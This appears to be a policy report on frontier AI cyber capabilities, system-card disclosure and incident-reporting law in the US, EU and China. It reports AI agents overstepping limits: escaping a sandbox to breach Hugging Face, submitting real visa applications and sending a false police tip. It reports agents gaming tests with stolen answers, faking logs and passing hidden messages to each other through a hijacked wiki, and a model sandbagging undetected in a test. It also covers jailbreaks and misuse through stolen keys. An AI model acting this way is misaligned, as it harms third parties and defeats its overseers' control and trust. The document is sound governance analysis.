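OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter, cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports its main cyber results. In one internal test, the models tried to exploit flaws made public between June and August 2026 in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, which runs the code in web pages. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing on the computer in 53.5 percent of attempts and Sol in 50.5 percent, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

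In separate tests by Irregular, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One allowed a malicious app to read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. Astra did not solve any of Irregular's 15 hardest challenges.

A regulator reading the card learns that OpenAI's own framework requires its strictest safeguards for both models, and can ask for evidence that they are in place. The card also reports that in early tests both models resisted jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards, less well than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI responded by adjusting what the models refuse, which thezvi regards as only a partial remedy. A regulator would want to know how much of the lost resistance this restored and how OpenAI measured it.

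Defenders learn from the card that someone using a model this strong without safeguards can often turn a recently published browser flaw into a working attack. A company that takes months to update its browsers should probably update them faster. But the card doesn't help protect a particular phone from the newly found flaw, because the testers are disclosing such flaws privately so that the makers can fix them first. Security researchers also learn that the models will refuse more of their legitimate requests. At launch, OpenAI planned to reduce refusals only for a smaller group that it approves separately, under a programme called Daybreak Red.

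An attacker learns from the card which models are worth trying to misuse. Sol nearly matched Astra on the browser test at a quarter of the price per token, and the reported drop in jailbreak resistance might encourage attempts at misuse. But the results include no exploit code or method. A skilled attacker could probably learn more by using the models for a day, so the card seems to help defenders and regulators more than it helps attackers.

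### Why a reported capability is a minimum

A model that completes a hacking task has shown that it can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the tester wrote poor instructions, used a weak harness or stopped too soon. The abilities that testers report are therefore a minimum, as AISI acknowledged about its results on Zero Energy.

The number of attempts alone can determine whether a test detects a capability. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of system in 5 percent of attempts, and that each attempt is independent. A tester who makes 10 attempts has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no success, and may then report that the model failed. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on similar systems has a more than 99 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

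By the same arithmetic, a few failures prove little. Ten failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 26 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out rates above 1 percent would take about 300 failures in a row.

Tests can also be too easy to measure further progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, and 100 percent in two categories of Irregular's tests, network attacks and vulnerability research. This may help explain why Irregular found no improvement in GPT-6.2 Astra, even though that model's success rate on OpenAI's browser test rose by 22 percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra could not improve on the tasks that GPT-6 Astra had already mastered, and the hardest tasks may have been out of reach for both models.

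Models may also deliberately underperform on tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform, the model did so without being detected. Researchers designed that test to provoke the behaviour, so it does not show that the model underperforms on its own initiative. But it does make a low score weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary software.

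The minimum applies to what a capable attacker could get from a model without its safeguards. OpenAI ran ExploitBench without the public version's safeguards, so the score overstates what an ordinary customer could do. AISI has found that cheating on tests can also inflate results.

The EU Code partly addresses these problems. It requires signatories to test with up-to-date methods of bringing out a model's abilities, and to match the skill and tools that attackers are likely to have. SB 53 requires developers to summarize the results but not to report how hard the testers tried. Results are much more useful when published with the number of attempts, the budget, the harness and whether safeguards were on. AISI published most of this for Zero Energy, including the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run (about $50, according to Engadget).

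### What disclosure can and cannot do

Disclosure should let outsiders compare models, but the cards that companies publish about their own models are poorly suited to this. In the harmful-requests section of its GPT-6 card, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare its scores with those in older cards. Comparing models from different companies is even harder, since each company can choose its own tests. The most useful comparisons come from outside testers such as AISI, which test several companies' models on the same task.

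Published frameworks let outsiders accuse a company of breaking its commitments. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as High risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against harmful behaviour by the model itself, and that the company had not applied them. The framework's loose wording gave OpenAI a defence. The company replied that the text was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods.

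Disclosure can also warn defenders, and the most useful warnings so far have gone beyond what the laws require. OpenAI gave notice about GPT-6 Astra in August, weeks before its release, whereas SB 53 allows a company to publish its report on the same day as the model. But OpenAI published the full system card only on release day, which gave defenders no time to prepare for what was in it. AISI, a public body, chose to publish results from its hardest range, and these prompted the NCSC to advise organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

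Disclosure requirements don't block attacks by themselves. A company can report that its model is highly capable at hacking, follow its own framework and release the model, and neither California's nor New York's law gives officials the power to stop the release. Disclosure can help later if it leads a software maker to fix a flaw sooner, or if a company tightens its safeguards because people are watching. Nobody has measured how often that happens.

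Independent graders have given the frameworks low scores. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have reached only 52 percent. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or specified what capability would make them pause development. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, gave no company better than a C+ overall in its 2025 safety indexes.

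These grades measure what companies have written down, and a company with a thin document may still have good practices. The criteria also reflect the graders' own view of good risk management. But the quality of the document matters a great deal under the California law, which punishes a company for departing from what it has written. If a framework doesn't say when the company must pause, the company can't violate it by failing to pause.

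A confidential report can contain more detail than a public one. A company may be willing to tell the AI Office which safeguards failed and how, but publishing those details could help attackers get past the safeguards again. Unpatched vulnerabilities have to stay secret for a time for the same reason. However, outside researchers cannot check the company's reasoning in a confidential report, and defenders may not hear about a danger that officials already know about.

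Companies could publish much of what the public needs, such as the conditions of a test, the number of attempts and the success rate, which can help defenders plan without showing anyone how to carry out an attack. They could send failure reports and unpatched flaws to an official, who would need the staff to assess them and the power to act. The AI Office has that power in law, and its first requests for information will show how well it can use it. California law requires the Office of Emergency Services to keep its summaries secure but does not require it to do anything else with them.

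## Which misuse incidents must be reported

System cards describe how a model behaved in tests before its release. Several governments now require AI developers to report incidents that happen during testing or after release. Legislators wrote most of these rules with disasters and models escaping human control in mind, so American state laws leave out almost every attack in which a person uses a model to break into someone's systems. European and Chinese rules can cover such an attack, though the European wording is vague.

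### California's definition

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature defined the term as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
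- a loss of control over a frontier model causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

Most cyberattacks injure nobody, so a developer that catches hackers using its model will usually have to report the attack only if a catastrophic risk materialized. The attack must have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or caused more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

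No other part of the definition mentions cyberattacks, so the law does not cover an attack that a person directs, whatever damage it does. If an extortion gang used a frontier model to shut down a group of hospitals, approving each main step, and 60 patients died, the model's developer would probably have no duty to tell the state.

A regulator might try to get round this by arguing over the word "meaningful", which the law does not define. In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, the operators chose the targets and decided at every main step whether to go ahead. It would be a stretch to say that their supervision was not meaningful, although a person spent only minutes approving attacks that the model had taken hours to prepare. It would also be a stretch to say that a model is "evading the control" of its developer when a user gets it past its safeguards with a cover story, since the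 model is still doing what its user asks and it is the user who evades the developer's control.

The billion-dollar threshold would exclude most cases anyway. Property includes intangible property, so stolen data can count, but the damage has to arise from a single incident. If the whole espionage campaign counted as one incident, its roughly 30 targets would have to lose more than $33 million each on average. If each break-in counted separately, one victim would have to lose more than $1 billion.

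Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's form only has to ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports.

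### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident almost word for word as California does. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a legal analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Illinois's SB 315 also defines the term identically. In both California and New York, a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion-dollar threshold.

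New York's deadline is much shorter. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe one has, so it can't wait until its investigation is complete. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Every frontier developer must report, but the state can fine only large ones for failing to.

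New York opened an online portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register there by 1 January 2027, when the state's AI safety law takes effect, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

New York's AI office may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead of the state's reporting rules, if the federal reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses the federal standard must send the state copies of its reports, and violating that standard counts as violating New York law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable, but only against companies that had chosen to rely on it.

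### The European Union and China

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" and sets a much lower threshold. In the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident or malfunction of an AI system counts if it "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
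- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to make an incident reportable, there is no monetary threshold, and it doesn't matter whether a person directed the model. The hospital attack would have to be reported.

It is less clear whether espionage must be reported. Copying a company's mailboxes destroys nothing, so it may not count as serious harm to property. Stealing personal records could arguably involve a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right in the EU. A developer might argue that a model that follows a criminal's instructions has not malfunctioned, although the word "incident" seems broad enough to cover such misuse. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that industry has widely criticised the confusion.

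Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code of Practice gives companies that signed it five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

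China's rule targets misuse most directly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Article 14 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, applies when a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activities. The provider must keep the records, report to the authorities and act against the user, for example by suspending the service.

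The Chinese article sets no minimum level of harm, so a provider's duty to report would not depend on whether an attack succeeded. But the article covers every kind of illegal activity, which in China includes some political speech, so a report could concern a dissident. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company's internal tests.

### Federal practice in the United States

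CNA explained in September 2026 that no federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Older laws require victims to disclose some incidents. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The victim of an AI-assisted attack may therefore have to report it, but usually won't know that a model was involved.

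The White House has demanded more, but no law backs the demand. On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up five days earlier, told AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm. The force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning to developers: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

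The demand came a day after Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications.

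The demand is probably not binding. On 17 October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the force, cited the visa incident as a reason the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026), which suggests that reporting is not yet mandatory. The force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, so they are due in early 2027. Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, is designing the process companies would use to report.

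Unlike the state laws, the demand might cover misuse. Hoefer says the force is looking broadly at incidents involving advanced models, including hacks and jailbreaks, in which a person makes the model misbehave.

A week later, the federal government's standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defence agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance that is narrower in this respect and wider in others. Under the definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a control incident needs no victim and no minimum damage. It can happen during development, testing or use, and an unauthorised payment or message counts as well as a hack. The agencies ask companies to notify the government and to share information publicly.

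But the definition covers only uninstructed actions, which excludes misuse, where the model does what its user wants. This makes sense in guidance on containing agents, since better containment would do little against a customer who lies about being a security tester. The agencies also cite an existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which would cover the break-in at the victim. Neither definition covers a developer's discovery that a customer has used its model to attack somebody.

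In June 2026, Congressman Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make some reporting compulsory. The Department of Commerce would designate the models that pose significant risks, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists what would count, including attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Because the last item covers what a model can do, a criminal's use of the model would matter mainly as evidence of that capability.

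### Two cases under every rule

The table applies each rule to the human-directed espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which nobody directed. It treats every rule as if it had been in force for both incidents, although SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after the espionage campaign, and New York's law does not apply yet.

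| Rule | Deadline | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | No. People supervised the attack, and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage | No, according to state officials, though the wording on deception leaves room for argument |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | No, for the same reasons | Same definition, so the same argument |
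| EU AI Act and Code | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for other serious harm | Possibly, if the theft seriously harmed property or breached rules on fundamental rights | OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers can dispute whether it had to |
| China's Interim Measures | No number of days | Yes, if the provider serves the public in mainland China | No. It was an internal test with no outside user |
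| White House demand | Immediately | Probably, since the force is looking at hacks and jailbreaks | Yes |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Voluntary | No. People directed the agent | Yes |
| Moran's bill, not yet law | 7 days | Unclear. It might count as evidence of a dangerous capability | Probably, as an attempt to evade human oversight |

No binding American rule in the table clearly covers either case. The Chinese rule covers the espionage campaign most clearly, but Anthropic attributes that campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. If that is right, reporting it to the Chinese government would do little good.

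### Why California did not count the Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It did not kill or injure anyone, and nothing suggests that it cost a billion dollars. The breach could therefore meet California's definition only under the part that deals with deception, and it would have to satisfy every element of that part.

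Arnold and Llerena considered each element separately in July. They thought the models arguably deceived OpenAI by bypassing its restrictions and trying to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and public reports at the time did not show whether they had hidden their actions.

Stronger evidence of deception came out after officials gave their view of the case on 10 August. Mission Local (2026) reports that a METR investigation published in late August found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

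The statute excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the breach arguably fell outside the exclusion, as Arnold and Llerena also thought. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED suggested when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The hardest element to meet is the requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase its potential to do harm, and that this incident fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. There is still a reasonable case that the element was met, because the law's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without human supervision and models that evade control. The breach was a small example of both,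 and this element requires a demonstration of risk, not actual harm.

The Office of Emergency Services did not publicly argue the case in this detail. It told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true in general, but it doesn't explain why this incident did not meet the threshold. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack.

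Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the law requires a company to know whether its model was deceptive and whether the risk rose before it can tell whether to file, when a report should help to answer those questions. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, that show advanced ability in fields such as cyber and biology, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Because current law requires only a few lines per report, they think it could cover many more events without burdening companies much.

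### Why the EU heard about it

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to both the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The case for reportability is easier to make under the EU definition than under California's, because the EU definition requires neither mass casualties nor deception. An intrusion into another company's systems could count as serious harm to property, and the Code sets a separate reporting deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

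The Next Web reports that the duties in Article 55 begin once a company places a model on the market. On that reading, a company has no duty to report what an unreleased model does, even if the model breaks into a European hospital. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the breach was an internal research model that it never released.

There are also reasons to think the reporting duty applied. The breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was presumably already on sale, since OpenAI's account distinguishes it from the "pre-release" model. OpenAI was a provider of released models, and the reporting duty, as quoted by act legal, refers to serious incidents without limiting them to a stage of development. The separate duty to notify the Commission when a model crosses the computing threshold can also apply before release. But OpenAI's report of the breach doesn't establish that it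 had to report, because it may have done so out of caution. It had signed the Code, and the Commission's power to fine it was due to begin within weeks.

If the narrow reading is right, the EU's rule is weakest for the models that companies use internally, which may pose the greatest risk. Arnold and Llerena expect these models to be more capable than those on sale, and to run with fewer safeguards during tests of their limits.

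### Incidents without damage

Several control incidents in 2026 caused little or no measurable harm. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover this. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission, which confirmed receiving it but would not say when. The Next Web points out that nobody has explained which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. Nothing was missing from the wiki, and the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting unintended, harmless behaviour. The American guidance would presumably treat it as a control incident, with no legal duty to report it.

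The deadlines also depend on when a developer notices an incident, because California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours both run from discovery. In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. If California's limit had applied, Anthropic might have met it.

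A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore discovers fewer incidents and has fewer deadlines to meet. Outside researchers found the wiki, and Hugging Face stopped the July break-in on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to an OpenAI test. The EU requirement to "keep track of" incidents partly solves this problem if the AI Office treats failing to look for incidents as a breach.

### Amendments and pending bills

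Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose such hacks. Eighteen days later, in the final days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor those models for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information, according to The Next Web. On 9 September Governor Newsom signed two other AI laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up independent audits and a state registry of auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* mentions no change to incident reporting.

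SB 53 was a compromise after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

In Congress, all of the proposals are unfinished:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would require developers to report AI incidents. Representative Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would override only those state laws that are weaker than it.
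- Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which is not yet a bill, would require prompt reports of lost control, dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
- Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill that would send reports of major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce and override some state reporting laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.
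- Moran's bill has not become law. In November he became a co-chair of a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write and advance AI bills.

Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and need a sponsor to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers, which makes a stricter text more likely, but President Trump can veto it.

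Cantwell's phrase "failures of critical safeguards" would come closest to covering misuse, because attackers usually have to get past a safeguard first. None of the other proposals clearly requires a developer to report that a customer used its model to break into a company.

A wider definition would still bind only the companies the law names. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York for selecting models by computing power, which is a poor indicator of how much freedom an agent has or which tools it can use. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Because the developers of such models seldom see how people use them, Matias and Zhang would extend reporting requirements to the other companies involved in putting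 a model to use.

A duty to report misuse would also need its own threshold. Anthropic's study covered 832 banned accounts, and a report on each would make the few that matter hard to find. A duty limited to confirmed break-ins would miss many real ones, because the developer often can't see whether an attack succeeded. OpenAI's proposed wording avoids both problems fairly well, because it refers to conduct that *could* get past another company's security. OpenAI suggested it only for models in training or evaluation. Without that limit, and with New York's reasonable-belief test for when the reporting period begins, it would cover both the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face breach.

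## What reporting can prevent

Some of the attacks in Anthropic's September report were over within hours, so a reporting deadline measured in days would have been too late to protect those victims. An incident report might still protect the attacker's next victims, or stop the attacker from moving to another company's model, but only if the developer notices the attack and someone acts on the report.

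### From the logs to a warning

Anthropic describes its work on misuse as a sequence of steps: detect the activity, investigate it, attribute it to someone, ban the accounts, strengthen the safeguards and share the findings. Some cases drop out at each step.

Filters that refuse harmful requests stop some misuse. The developer has to find the rest by monitoring accounts, which works badly when an attacker uses an honest customer's account. Anyone who steals an API key, the string of characters that identifies a paying customer to an AI service, can use the service in that customer's name. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026 and worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the real owners' requests. The hacktivist got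 inside at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked.

Sometimes the developer doesn't hold the records. Customers often reach a model through a reseller or a cloud provider, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that these companies may control the technical evidence. Outsiders can provide some of the missing information. Anthropic uncovered a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. Tips about hacking are probably rarer, because victims seldom know that a model was involved.

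Once a developer notices suspicious activity, it has to work out which accounts belong to the same attacker. If it bans only some of them, the attack can continue. Attackers also divide their work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that they may use different AI models at different points in an operation, so each developer may see only a fragment that looks harmless. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report stole an AI vendor's keys to several developers' models, and none of those developers could see everything the criminal did with them.

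The company then decides whether it must report the case. American state laws exclude almost every attack that a person directs, so most cases go unreported unless the company volunteers them. Where a rule applies, the reporting threshold often depends on the damage, which the company usually cannot see.

AI companies can take months to disclose incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga lists delays in this year's control incidents. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model committed in May. Disclosure can be faster in misuse cases. Anthropic notified organisations during its ten-day investigation of the Chinese espionage campaign, in which an outsider was responsible and the company had less reason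 to be embarrassed.

What happens after a report depends on who receives it. The quickest response is for the developer to close the accounts itself, but attackers open new ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after being banned. Closing accounts also achieves little if the model wasn't helping the attackers much. In a case involving Russian-speaking malware developers, OpenAI disabled the accounts and shared technical traces with industry partners, but found no evidence that its models had given the group anything it could not have got from public sources.

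A warning helps victims more if it is specific. The hacktivist tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would reinfect the system. A victim told only that it had been breached might well restore those backups and let the attacker back in. The developer's logs may be the only place where the tampering is visible.

Developers can also share indicators, traces such as server addresses and malware files that other companies can look for in their own records. Indicators go out of date quickly. The Russian espionage group worked from disposable servers, and its agents rebuilt any malware that was detected. Improvements to safeguards last longer. After studying the 832 banned accounts, Anthropic updated the classifiers built into Claude, automated detectors that look for signs of misuse, to catch the highest-risk attackers. The update also protects against imitators, but only those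 who use Claude.

### A funnel with invented numbers

Nobody knows how many cases drop out at each step, so the figures in this table are invented. The table follows 1,000 attack campaigns that use one company's model. In half of the campaigns it notices, the company can link the activity to a single attacker, and 80 percent of those campaigns are reportable. Recipients act successfully on half of the reports that arrive in time to protect a later victim.

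| Invented example | 15-day deadline | 3-day deadline | Instant reporting | 15-day deadline, four times as many noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns using the model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Company notices | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Links to one attacker | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Counts as reportable | 40 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Report arrives in time | 10 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Recipient acts successfully | 5 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

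Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 3 doubles the number of campaigns interrupted, from 5 to 10 out of 1,000. Even instant reporting interrupts only 20, because the company never notices 900 of the campaigns. If the company noticed four times as many, reporting would interrupt 20 under the 15-day deadline and 80 if it were instant.

The last column is probably too optimistic. Companies tend to notice careless attackers first, so the extra 300 campaigns would be harder to trace and fewer of them would reach the bottom row. The "reportable" row is also too high for attacks that people direct. Under California's current definition it would be close to zero, and the deadline would then make no difference.

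### Lessons from nine other industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It groups the choices a designer faces into seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Choices | Experience elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from failures, or holding someone to account | Few systems do both, because the prospect of fines discourages candid reports |
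| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims; a regulator or a neutral body | Consumers with a faulty product told the seller 81 percent of the time and a government agency 10 percent |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most industries handle these through separate systems |
| How far the harm got | Hazard, near miss or actual harm | In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported incidents harmed nobody |
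| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Manufacturers under a legal duty file about 90 percent of the reports in one US drug and device database |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Fear of exposure deters individuals, but anonymous reports are hard to follow up |
| Follow-up | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | 22 US agencies run at least 45 cyber reporting requirements, some of which overlap |

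Aviation has the most admired voluntary reporting system. Pilots and other staff report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with certain exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. A neutral host and a promise of confidentiality are evidently not enough to secure wide participation. According to the study, AI developers probably wouldn't join more readily, since they compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information.

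The aviation model also fits misuse less well than it fits control incidents. A pilot who reports a mistake is admitting to something they did and saw happen, while an AI developer that reports misuse is describing a stranger's crime, only part of which it saw. The developer's report is therefore less complete, but the case for keeping it voluntary is also weaker, because the developer has less to admit.

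The best evidence that mandatory reporting reduces harm comes from data breach laws. A 2023 analysis that the study cites found that consumers filed 10.1 percent fewer identity theft complaints where companies had to report breaches to the state's attorney general. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. The laws may have worked by pushing companies to improve their security. If so, a duty to report customers' crimes would have a weaker effect on AI developers, unless developers also had to report which safeguard failed.

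The study does not compare the costs of reporting with its benefits. It also excludes attacks in which outsiders compromise an AI system, so its lessons apply to jailbreaks and stolen keys only by analogy.

### GovAI's recommendations

The research organisation GovAI recommends that governments make seven changes to reporting rules in its September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Control incidents prompted the brief, but much of its advice would also help with misuse.

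Mandatory reporting would cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. When someone misuses a model in an attack, a duty to report near misses would let the developer report it without first finding out whether the attack succeeded.

GovAI also calls for more reliable agent attribution, meaning better ways to tell which agent took an action and whose agent it was. Of the seven changes, this one could do the most to help developers notice more attacks, because a victim who could identify the agent could alert the company behind it. But if attribution relies on a mark that the agent carries, criminals who build their own harness can leave the mark out.

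Rules would specify which data developers must keep. An investigator who links two accounts used months apart needs the older account's records, but a company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to keep them. The nine-industry study cites research suggesting that such companies may deliberately write less down.

Under the other recommendations, governments would pilot safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. Independent investigators would examine serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they had done so and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The EU currently requires neither independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons.

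In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill that, according to ExecutiveGov, would create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks, with no power to regulate. America's transport accident investigators also have no regulatory power, which makes companies more willing to cooperate, according to the nine-industry study.

### Channels that already exist

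The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about the most serious risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists three kinds of information they can share: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them; and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only to make AI safer and more secure, for example to profile attackers or improve their safeguards.

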